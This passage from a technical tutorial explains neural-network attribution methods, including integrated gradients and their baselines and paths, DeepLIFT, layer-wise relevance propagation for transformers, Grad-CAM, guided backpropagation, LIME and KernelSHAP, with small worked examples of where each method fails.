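| Constant colour | Give every pixel the same colour | Pixels of that colour get no credit |
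| Maximum distance | Move every pixel to the valid value farthest from its own | The baseline still contains much information about the original |
| Blurred image | Average each pixel with its neighbours | Pixels that resemble their neighbours may get too little credit |
| Uniform noise | Draw every pixel at random from the valid range | Pixels that happen to match the noise get no credit |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the original | Narrow noise keeps the baseline close to the input |
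| Training images | Use other images from the dataset | The attributions depend on which images the analyst picks |

The Gaussian baseline can reintroduce saturation. In the running example, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 around (2, 0.5), about 98% of the baselines lie on the flat part of f, as does the entire line from each of them to the input, so each gives attributions of (0, 0).

Averaging over many baselines makes the result depend less on a single random draw, and SHAP and Captum both offer this for a background set. But the analyst still has to choose the distribution. Sturmfels and colleagues consider baselines difficult to compare quantitatively, so measurement doesn't easily settle the choice. The application often suggests an answer. For example, a bank explaining a refusal could use accepted applicants as baselines, since the person it turned down probably wants to know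 how she differs from them.

### Trouble along the straight line

Even with a sensible baseline, the inputs on the path between the baseline and the actual input may not be sensible. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dim photograph, which a network can probably handle. But the midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure, and a baseline of random noise produces a photograph covered in static. The network's gradients at these points still count towards the attributions.

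Even with a black baseline, integrating along the line can add noise to the attributions. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) plots the slopes along the line for one photograph. From about t = 0.3 onwards, the output hardly changed, but the gradient stayed large. The pixels' contributions from this stretch nearly cancelled when summed, as completeness requires, but they remained in the individual attributions. Slopes at different points on the line also tended to be similar, so they didn't average out, and irrelevant pixels received visible attributions.

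Guided integrated gradients choose the path as they go, with the aim of avoiding regions with large slopes:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the slope for every pixel.
2. Among the pixels that haven't reached their final values, pick the 10% with the smallest absolute slopes.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values, and credit each with its slope times the distance it moved.
4. Recompute the slopes and repeat until the image is complete.

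With a black baseline and a photograph of a house finch, this method produced much less noise away from the bird than the straight line did. Kapishnikov and colleagues report that it outperformed related methods in nearly all their experiments. It takes about as much computation as ordinary integrated gradients, but each step depends on the one before, so the steps for a single image can't run in parallel.

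The guided method gives cleaner maps, but its attributions can depend on the units of the features. For x1 · x2 at (1, 2) with a zero baseline, ordinary integrated gradients give (1, 1). The guided method moves only the feature with the smallest slope. The slopes are tied at the start, so it moves both features slightly. From then on x2 has the smaller slope, so it moves all the way to 2 while x1 is still close to 0 and the output barely rises. Then x1 moves and receives almost all of the attribution, which gives roughly (2, 0). If x1 is measured in units a tenth as large, its input value becomes 10, its slope becomes the smaller one, and the attributions become roughly (0, 2). This matters less for pixels, which share a scale, but it would be a serious problem for a table with income in one column and age in another.

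Kapishnikov and colleagues limit such detours with anchors, points where the path must return to the straight line. One anchor halfway along the line changes the attributions in the original units to (1.5, 0.5), and more anchors bring them closer to (1, 1).

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, replace dimming with blurring. Their path starts from a blurred version of the image and gradually sharpens it. The attributions can also show at what level of detail the network recognises an object. They demonstrated the method on recognising objects, eye disease and sounds, and describe its explanations as cleaner than those of earlier techniques. They also say it removes the need to choose a baseline. Users no longer have to set one in the software, but the attributions still explain a difference from a blurred image.

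Researchers are still proposing new paths. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also takes a coarse-to-fine approach, and it cites earlier variants that use Riemannian geometry or build the path iteratively from gradients. Sarpong and Commey also list paths defined by a generative model. They treat the path and the baseline as separate assumptions that a study should report, since two maps labelled "integrated gradients, black baseline" may have been computed along different paths.

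## Methods that change the backward pass

Integrated gradients need many backward passes to explain one prediction, but several other methods need only one. These methods replace some derivatives with other multipliers, either to avoid the zero slopes of saturated ReLUs or to produce clearer maps.

The derivative of the output with respect to one feature is a sum over all paths from that feature to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the derivatives of its nonlinear steps. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that two popular methods, DeepLIFT and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, keep this calculation but replace the derivative of each nonlinear step with a different factor. A programmer can therefore implement either method in a few lines of code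 by overriding the derivative of the nonlinear steps.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compares the input with a baseline. It runs both forward through the network and records what every nonlinear step receives and returns. Its Rescale rule then replaces the slope of a step σ with

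(σ(z) − σ(z′)) / (z − z′)

where z is what the step receives for the input and z′ what it receives for the baseline. If the two are almost equal, the ordinary slope takes over, to avoid dividing by nearly zero.

In the running example, f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), with input (2, 0.5) and baseline (0, 0):

1. The ReLU receives 1 for the baseline and returns 1. It receives −1.5 for the input and returns 0.
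2. The ratio is (0 − 1) / (−1.5 − 1) = 0.4, although the slope at the input is 0.
3. Each feature enters the ReLU with weight −1, and the ReLU enters the output with weight −1, so each feature's multiplier is (−1) × 0.4 × (−1) = 0.4.
4. Multiplying by the distance that each feature moved gives 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Integrated gradients gave the same result. The ReLU's input changes at a constant rate on the straight line from baseline to input, so the ReLU's average slope along that line equals the ratio in step 2. The two methods therefore give the same result in any network with a single layer of such nonlinear steps.

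They can disagree when there are more layers. Suppose a second network caps x1 at 1 before doing the same calculation:

u = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1), f = 1 − ReLU(1 − u − x2)

As long as neither feature is negative, this network computes the same function, because any x1 above 1 already puts the output at its maximum. Integrated gradients still give (0.8, 0.2), since they depend only on the function's slopes. DeepLIFT's ratio is 1/2 at the cap and 2/3 at the final ReLU, whose input falls from 1 to −0.5. Its attributions become 2 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.67 for x1 and 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.33 for x2. DeepLIFT thus violates implementation invariance, because it averages each step's slope separately and multiplies the averages instead of averaging the product along the line.

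How much this matters depends on the network. Sarpong and Commey note in their survey that Rescale approaches integrated gradients when the input is close to the baseline. Ancona and colleagues found DeepLIFT a good approximation of integrated gradients in most of their tests, especially with simple models, but it failed in recurrent networks that multiply internal values together. They give the example ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2). At (2, 1) with a zero baseline, the output is 1, but the modified chain rule credits each feature with the whole product, for a total of 2.

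DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in scores. For ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input gives x a score of 0 just below x = 10 but a score of 10.1 at x = 10.1, where the output is only 0.1. With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0.1 at x = 10.1.

Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, for inputs that cancel each other out. It splits a neuron's incoming contributions into positive and negative groups and averages each group's effect with and without the other. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), Rescale gives all the credit to x1, as integrated gradients do, while RevealCancel gives each feature 0.5, which is also the Shapley value. In the running example, both contributions to the ReLU are negative, so RevealCancel leaves the attributions at (0.8, 0.2), while the Shapley values are (0.75, 0.25).

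Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on handwritten digits by erasing up to a fifth of an image's pixels to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. Erasing the pixels selected by RevealCancel was the most effective. In simulated DNA, a network had to detect whether two short patterns occurred together. Rescale, integrated gradients and gradient times input sometimes missed one of the patterns, and RevealCancel corrected this. On this task, RevealCancel worked best when applied only to the fully connected layer, with Rescale in the convolutional layers, because RevealCancel can assign importance to noise that never activates a neuron. DeepSHAP, in the SHAP library, builds on DeepLIFT.

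### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, needs no explicit baseline. It starts with the output's value, calls it relevance, and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed. The most common version is the epsilon rule:

Ri = Σj [ zij / (Σk zkj + ε · sign(Σk zkj)) ] Rj

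Here zij is neuron i's value times the weight connecting it to neuron j, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A nonlinear step with one input and one output passes its relevance back unchanged, which *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls the identity rule.

The aim is conservation, meaning that the relevance in each layer adds up to the output. If a neuron has relevance 8 and receives contributions of 3 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get relevance 6 and 2. If the denominator in the rule includes biases (constant terms), they also receive a share, so the features' attributions may add up to less or more than the output.

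The epsilon rule amounts to replacing each nonlinear step's slope with σ(z)/z, its output divided by its input. For a ReLU, that ratio is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, the same as the slope. In a ReLU network with negligible ε, LRP is therefore gradient times input, as Ancona and colleagues prove. If the network also has no biases, the LRP attributions add up to the output and equal those of DeepLIFT with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients give the same result, because the gradient of such a network stays constant along the line from zero to the input.

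Biases break this agreement. In the running example at (2, 0.5), the ReLU returns 0, so the epsilon rule assigns all the relevance to the constant 1 in the formula and (0, 0) to the features, which means it doesn't solve saturation here.

LRP can also give poor results with other nonlinear functions. A sigmoid returns about 0.5 when its input z is near zero, so at z = 0.01 the ratio LRP uses, output divided by input, is about 50, although the sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that in such cases LRP concentrated its attributions on a few features and failed to produce meaningful maps.

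### Relevance in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, need extra rules. A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention layer updates a token's vector with a weighted sum of "value" vectors from the tokens it can draw on. The layer also computes the weights from the tokens, by taking dot products of "query" and "key" vectors and applying softmax to the results. Since both the weights and the values depend on the input, a rule for sums with fixed weights doesn't determine how to divide the relevance between them.

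Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022 to treat the attention weights as constants and send all the relevance to the values. A token then gets no credit for directing attention to another token. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, propagate relevance through both. At each product, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each factor, which avoids the double counting seen with DeepLIFT. It passes the weights' share back through softmax using a linear approximation:

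R(si) = si · (R(ai) − ai Σk R(ak))

where si is a score and ai the resulting attention weight. This step doesn't generally conserve relevance. If all the scores are 0, for example, it passes back nothing, whatever relevance arrived.

Normalisation creates a different problem, because a transformer repeatedly divides its vectors by a measure of their size. Doubling a vector before this step leaves the result unchanged, so gradient times input sums to zero over the vector, apart from the effect of a small stabilising constant. LRP holds the divisor at its forward-pass value, which turns the step into multiplication by a constant and lets relevance pass through intact. Attribution graphs, which trace a language model's internal steps, freeze the same divisor. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the whole LRP procedure as the input times a modified gradient, which takes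 one backward pass.

Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than alternative methods on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tests LRP on three models trained on the gene activity of single cells. It reports that LRP was more faithful than integrated gradients, gradient times input and attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers and ignores the values. AttnLRP scored 1.283, 0.945 and 5.140 on the three models, while the LRP rule with constant attention weights scored 1.198, 1.085 and 4.948, so neither was ahead on all three.

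*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP also violates implementation invariance. For example, at (2, 3, 4) the output of x1 · x2 · x3 is 24. AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the two factors at each multiplication, so it assigns (6, 6, 12) if the network computes (x1 · x2) · x3 and (12, 6, 6) if it computes x1 · (x2 · x3), even though the function is the same.

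You et al. then compared both attention rules with leave-one-out, which removes one feature at a time and measures the change in the output. They tested BERT, an older language model, on two sets of film reviews and found that treating attention weights as constants agreed better with leave-one-out. The advantage came mainly from the middle and late layers, and AttnLRP's treatment could be more useful in early ones. AttnLRP still did better on tests that insert or delete many features in order of importance. Leave-one-out isn't a neutral standard either. In the running example it gives (0.5, 0), with no credit for x2, because x1 alone is enough to reach the maximum.

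Two 2025 papers develop these rules further. *Revisiting LRP* adds attribution for token positions. *Always Keep Your Promises* applies rules to the individual operations that the software records during the forward pass, so a new architecture doesn't need new layer rules.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016 for convolutional image networks, keeps the true derivatives but stops the backward pass early. The last convolutional layer produces a set of grids, called feature maps, each of which records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average slope and adds them up:

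αk = (1/N) Σp ∂S/∂Ak(p)

M(p) = ReLU(Σk αk Ak(p))

S is the class logit, Ak(p) is the value of feature map k at position p, and N is the number of positions. The final ReLU removes positions that count against the class.

Grad-CAM's map is coarse because it has only as many cells as the convolutional layer it is computed from. In ResNet-50, the last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, so in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, though it also depends on pixels outside that square. Grad-CAM can show that the evidence for "dog" lies on the left and the evidence for "cat" on the right, but not whether the network used the dog's eye or the fur around it. Software usually enlarges the grid smoothly, which makes the map look more detailed than it is.

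Averaging the slopes does no harm in ResNet-50, because the network averages each feature map before the final layer, so the slopes are the same at every position. In a network with several fully connected layers, a feature map could have a slope of 1 on the left and −1 on the right. The average slope would be 0, and the feature map would contribute nothing to the Grad-CAM map, however much it affected the logit.

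Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed multiplying the Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail. Because that detail comes from guided backpropagation, it has the same faults.

### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation (2014) applies the ordinary backward rule at each ReLU and also sets negative gradients to zero. DeconvNet, an earlier method, sets negative gradients to zero without applying the ordinary rule.

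The table compares the factors these methods use at a ReLU and the resulting attributions in the running example, with a zero baseline for DeepLIFT. Guided backpropagation has no factor for the input's size, so the table lists its slopes multiplied by the input.

| Method | Factor at the ReLU | Attributions at (0.3, 0.5) | Attributions at (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 if its input is positive, otherwise 0 | (0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
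| DeepLIFT, Rescale | Change in output / change in input | (0.3, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| LRP, epsilon rule | Output / input | (0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation times input | 1 if its input and the incoming slope are both positive, otherwise 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Guided backpropagation fails even at (0.3, 0.5), where both true slopes are 1. The ReLU enters the output with weight −1, so the gradient reaching it is negative, and guided backpropagation sets it to zero.

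On photographs, guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines that look more convincing than a speckled gradient map. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue that these outlines are mostly a partial copy of the photograph. They start with a small convolutional network with random weights. A random filter that responds to an image patch slightly resembles it. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded, all with positive coefficients, so their random differences average out and the patch remains. The plain gradient adds the same filters with both positive and negative coefficients, so the resemblance also cancels, leaving noise.

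With enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately recovers the whole image from an untrained network with random weights. With a realistic number of filters, this works only if the filters are small. A fully connected random network produced only noise. Training changes which image patches are kept, but the selection depends little on the class. For example, trained convolutional layers filter out patches without edges.

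Experiments on VGG-16, a trained image network, were consistent with this account. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes across 10,000 images. Plain gradient maps differed much more than guided backpropagation or DeconvNet maps did. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two stayed almost the same.

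### Rules that lose the later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found a related fault in versions of LRP that count only positive contributions. The z+ rule divides a neuron's relevance among the inputs that contribute positively, in proportion to their contributions. Each layer therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Under fairly general conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches rank 1, so every starting vector comes out pointing in nearly the same direction.

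Two neurons per layer are enough to show the effect. Suppose that, in every layer, the first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second neuron passes on 40% and 60%. Start with all the relevance on one class, then on the other:

| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
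| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five layers, the two classes have nearly the same explanation. In VGG-16, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were also almost identical for a photograph containing both animals. Later layers can barely affect such a map, although they determine the final classification. Tests that randomise a network's weights show the same fault.

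Sixt and colleagues also sent random relevance vectors backwards through three trained networks and measured how closely they aligned. The vectors reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, under all the modified rules tested, with two main exceptions: DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. The vectors also aligned less closely in VGG-16 under an LRP variant that gives negative contributions a large weight, but its maps were noisy.

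DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because its positive and negative contributions can affect each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. Methods that use true gradients, including integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, also avoid it. AttnLRP keeps relevance of both signs, so the theorem about non-negative matrices doesn't apply to it. Using the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers and a convergent rule below them helps only partly. In VGG-16, the later layers could then make whole regions brighter or darker but couldn't bring out different details within them.

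The fault was easy to miss because most photographs in the standard datasets contain one main object, so a map that outlines it looks right for the predicted class. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that these maps represent the input information used in a decision, not a score for each input. Under this interpretation, a map of a cat beside a dog may show which edges the network detected, but not which of them counted towards "cat".

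## Fitting a local surrogate with LIME and KernelSHAP

Gradient methods need access to the inside of a network, but a surrogate needs only its answers. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) switches parts of the input on and off and fits a weighted sum to the resulting outputs. For a photograph it works as follows, with the default settings that Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe:

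1. Group the pixels into d patches of similar colour.
2. Draw 1,000 random masks. A mask z has a 1 for each patch to keep and a 0 for each patch to remove, and a coin flip decides each entry.
3. Build an image from each mask by filling the removed patches with their own average colour.
4. Run the network on each image and record its output, usually the probability of one class.
5. Give each image a weight π(z) that shrinks as the mask removes more patches.
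6. Fit a weighted sum g(z) = φ0 + φ1z1 + … + φdzd to the recorded outputs.
7. Read the coefficients φ1, …, φd as the attributions, and highlight the patches with the largest positive ones.

The fit in step 6 minimises

Σj π(zj) (f(xj) − g(zj))² + Ω(g)

where xj is the image built from mask zj, and Ω is a penalty on complicated surrogates. The default is ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients and so shrinks them all. Ribeiro and colleagues instead limited the surrogate to K nonzero coefficients. They chose the K features with Lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to exactly zero, and then refitted those features by least squares.

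For text, the mask deletes words. For tables, LIME divides each column into bins (quartiles by default) and counts a feature as present if its sampled value falls in the same bin as the original value.

The fill in step 3 affects the result. A patch of uniform colour looks the same after LIME replaces it with its average colour, so its coefficient can be near zero even if the network relies on it. *GLIME* (2023) lists black and blurred patches as common alternatives.

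### Four masks by hand

The running example f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2), with input (2, 0.5) and zeros as the fill, has only four masks, so sampling is unnecessary. The last column shows the best weighted sum, g(z) = 0.125 + 0.75z1 + 0.25z2, when all four masks count equally and there is no penalty.

| Mask | Altered input | Output of f | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.125 |
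| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 0.875 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 0.5) | 1 | 1.125 |

The attributions are (0.75, 0.25). R-squared, the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces, is 0.91. No weighted sum can fit all four outputs exactly, because the effect of each feature depends on whether the other is present.

Leave-one-out, also known as occlusion or feature ablation, needs only d + 1 queries and no regression. It gave (0.5, 0) for this input earlier, but at (2, 2) it would give (0, 0), because either feature alone keeps the output at 1.

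### Shapley values

Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φi = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the running example, the two orders gave (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Their average is (0.75, 0.25), the same as the equally weighted fit.

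Lundberg and Lee argue for these values as the only attributions of the form g that are complete, give zero to features missing from the input, and are consistent. Consistency means that a feature's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present.

The formula needs the output for every subset of the features, which is over a million subsets for 20 features. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values with a regression like LIME's but uses this weight for a mask that keeps the features in S:

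π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the empty mask and the full mask, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. Among the other masks, those that keep the fewest or the most features have the largest weights. With ten features, a mask that keeps one feature has 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five.

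This particular weighting makes the regression return Shapley values, for the following reason:

1. Take the best-fitting coefficients and move a little credit from feature j to feature i. The total stays the same, and the surrogate's output changes only for masks that contain exactly one of the two.
2. The fit was already the best, so this move can't reduce the error. Setting the derivative of the error to zero shows that φi − φj is a weighted average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) over all sets T of the other features. The weight of each T is the kernel's weight for a mask of size |T| + 1.
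3. There are C(d − 2, t) sets T of size t. Multiplying this number by the kernel's weight gives 1/d for every t, so all sizes count equally in the average.
4. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the formula for i gives the same average, again with all sizes counting equally.
5. The coefficients and the Shapley values therefore have the same differences between features. They also have the same total, v(all features) − v(none), so they are identical.

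In the running example, T can only be the empty set, so φ1 − φ2 = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Since φ1 + φ2 = 1, this gives (φ1, φ2) = (0.75, 0.25) again.

### Where LIME and Shapley values part company

A fit that weights all masks equally gives each feature its average effect over all subsets of the other features, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value averages within each subset size first and then across sizes. With two features, there is only one subset of each size, so the two values are equal. With ten features, the empty set and the full set of the other nine are 2 of the 512 subsets, so they get 0.4% of the weight in the Banzhaf value but 20% in the Shapley value.

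Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that outputs 1 only if a certain shape is fully visible. If the shape spans p patches, LIME gives each of them a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1), which they confirmed on a handwritten digit with 1,000 samples per run. Each patch's Shapley value is 1/p by symmetry, while occlusion gives each patch a score of 1 because removing any of them hides part of the shape.

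| Patches the shape spans | Occlusion | Shapley value | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

Suppose the model also adds 0.01 to its output whenever an unrelated patch is present. LIME would rank that patch above each of the shape's ten patches, although those ten together raise the output by 1. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) likewise found that the choice between LIME's kernel and the Shapley kernel significantly changes the credit for non-linear effects.

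### Different samples, different answers

With more than a few features, both methods have to sample masks, so a second run can give different attributions. Suppose KernelSHAP draws ten masks in the running example and gets (1, 0) seven times and (0, 1) three times. The regression then returns (0.85, 0.15) instead of (0.75, 0.25).

In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) repeated the estimate 250 times for one prediction on census data. Nearly all the error came from variation between runs rather than systematic bias. They recommend pairing each mask with its complement, which keeps the features that the first one removes. Every feature is then present in exactly half of the masks, and in the running example any number of pairs gives the exact answer. Pairing also reduced the variation in their experiments. They also provide uncertainty estimates, so a user can keep sampling until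 the attributions are precise enough. The variance of their unbiased version is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many queries.

LIME's weights can make the problem worse. A common choice is exp(−D²/σ²). If D is the Euclidean distance between a mask and the one that keeps every patch, D² is the number of removed patches. With σ = 0.25, removing a single patch cuts the weight to about one ten-millionth, so the few masks closest to the original image dominate the regression. Such masks are rare when a coin flip decides whether to keep each patch. With 20 patches, only about 2% of runs with 1,000 masks include one that removes exactly one patch. GLIME builds the weights into the sampling distribution, so it draws masks close to the original more often.

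Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, compared LIME and GLIME on 18 combinations of tabular dataset and neural network. They changed each input slightly and measured the overlap between the top five features before and after, where 1 means identical sets. GLIME's explanations were slightly more stable, with an average overlap of 0.903 compared with 0.878 for LIME. They did not fit better, as the average R-squared was 0.502 for both methods.

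Choosing which patches to remove by coin flip causes another problem when there are many patches. With 100 patches, about 96% of masks remove between 40 and 60. If the network fails to recognise the object in nearly all of these images, its outputs hardly vary, and the regression has little variation from which to estimate each patch's effect. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) links such unbalanced outputs to poor explanations. It recommends plotting the outputs against the number of removed patches and proposes stratified sampling, which divides the samples into groups and draws from each.

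### A width that decides the answer

More samples don't help if the attributions depend on the kernel. LIME's default weight for images is

π(z) = exp(−(1 − √k)² / (2ν²))

where k is the share of patches that the mask keeps and ν is the width, 0.25 by default. In the running example, an unpenalised fit with this kernel gives:

| Width ν | Attributions |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.50, 0.00) |
| 0.5 | (0.60, 0.10) |
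| 1 | (0.72, 0.22) |
| Very large | (0.75, 0.25) |

At the default width, the empty mask has almost no weight, and the surrogate gives the same result as occlusion. In a photograph with 100 patches, typical masks keep about half the patches and have a weight near 0.5 at the same width, so the fit is much closer to equal weighting. The effect of a given width therefore depends on the number of features.

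Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, found a more troubling case in LIME for tabular data. Their model was 10x1 − 10x2, with eight other features that it ignored. At width 1, LIME gave x1 a coefficient of about 11.4 and x2 about −4.1, although their slopes are equal in size. At width 0.53, the coefficient of x2 vanished. LIME correctly gave the ignored features values near zero. They proved that, for a linear model, each coefficient is proportional to the feature's slope, but the factor differs between features and can be zero.

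*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) later qualified this result. In its setting the width couldn't cancel a coefficient, and it attributes the earlier finding to simplified assumptions about how LIME samples within bins. But the number of bins could cancel one. For one linear model with ten features, going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero. This can happen because a coefficient compares the average output when a feature stays in its bin with the average when it leaves, and the two averages can be equal for a bin in the middle of the range.

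Garreau and von Luxburg regard the choice of width as an open problem. In practice, users can repeat the explanation with several widths and bin counts, and distrust any feature whose attribution appears under some settings but not others. KernelSHAP has no width to set, but only because its user accepts the Shapley value's way of dividing credit among features.

### When a weighted sum doesn't fit

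Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a weighted sum may fit poorly if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and suggested reporting an estimate of the fit with each explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg found that the surrogate's output at the input generally differs from the model's, even when the model is linear, because binning the features discards their exact values.

Khadka and colleagues address the problem with ABLE, which uses different samples. LIME's samples may all get the same predicted class if the input lies far from the decision boundary, where the predicted class switches. ABLE therefore samples points near the input and changes each one slightly to flip its predicted class. It then changes the flipped point just enough to restore the original class, which gives a pair of points close together on opposite sides of the boundary. ABLE fits a logistic regression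 to these pairs.

The best version of ABLE had an average R-squared of 0.906, against 0.502 for LIME. But each method was tested on points from its own neighbourhood, so part of the gap may come from an easier test. ABLE also has a slightly different purpose from LIME, which is to explain what separates the classes at the nearest part of the boundary.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, replace LIME's weighted sum with a neural decision tree. They fit an ordinary decision tree to the samples, convert it into a small neural network whose splits are gradual rather than sharp, and train that network further. On a dataset of Californian house prices, R-squared rose from 0.297 with a linear surrogate to 0.960 with the tree-based one. The tree-based surrogate fitted better on seven of their eight datasets. On the eighth, Ames Housing, its R-squared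 was 0.713, compared with 0.865 for the linear surrogate.

The better fit can make explanations less repeatable. On images of handwritten digits, the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs was 0.816 for the neural tree and 0.980 for the linear surrogate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that such variation can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but someone who runs the method only once can't tell whether she has received that one.

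In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion on 32 datasets. Explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on the dataset's complexity and the distribution of its features, and models that predicted better didn't always have better explanations.

### Inputs that never occur

Even a surrogate that fits perfectly could describe the model's behaviour on the wrong inputs. A photograph with a third of its patches greyed out is unlike the images in an ordinary training set, and the network's response to it may have little to do with how it recognises normal photographs. Sarpong and Commey list such unrealistic inputs as a common cause of failure in attribution.

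One remedy is to sample more realistic inputs. CALIME, a variant of LIME, infers causal relations between columns from a reference dataset and preserves them when it generates samples. In Khadka and colleagues' comparison, it fitted better than LIME, with an average R-squared of 0.612. However, its top features before and after a slight change to the input had an overlap of only 0.435, and each explanation took about a minute, compared with a fraction of a second for LIME.

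For Shapley values, the choice lies in the definition of v(S). The first section described two ways to fill in absent features: draw them from the whole dataset, or only from cases that match the features present. Let x be the input, X a random input from the data, and R the features not in S. The two definitions are then:

- **Marginal (interventional):** v(S) = E[f(xS, XR)]
- **Conditional (observational):** v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS]

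The conditional and marginal averages agree if the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional average, but KernelSHAP usually uses the marginal one because conditional averages over many features are hard to estimate.

Correlated features can cause problems, as an extreme case shows. Suppose x2 always equals x1, both average zero, and the input is (2, 2). The models x1 and 11x1 − 10x2 give the same output for every input that can occur.

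| Model | Marginal Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 11x1 − 10x2 | (22, −20) | (1, 1) |

Marginal filling correctly gives zero to x2 in the first model, which ignores it. In the second, it produces two large attributions that nearly cancel, because it tests impossible inputs such as (2, 0), where the output is 22. Conditional filling avoids those inputs, but it gives x2 half the credit in the first model and can't distinguish the two models. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden column should therefore use marginal filling, since conditional filling could flag a column that is only correlated with one the model uses.

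Correlations can also mislead a user even when the attribution describes the model correctly. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example in which x1 is a useful signal plus noise and x2 is the noise alone. The best model is x1 − x2, so x2 gets a large weight although it contains no information about the signal. In a non-linear version of this problem, LIME and KernelSHAP both gave substantial importance to the noise feature. The paper's method, PatternLocal, measures how each feature varies with the surrogate's output across nearby training data, and it gave the noise feature almost no importance. PatternLocal suits a scientist looking for features related to the outcome, but an engineer who wants to know what happens if the sensor measuring x2 breaks needs the original attribution.

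## Why gradients and surrogates can answer the same question

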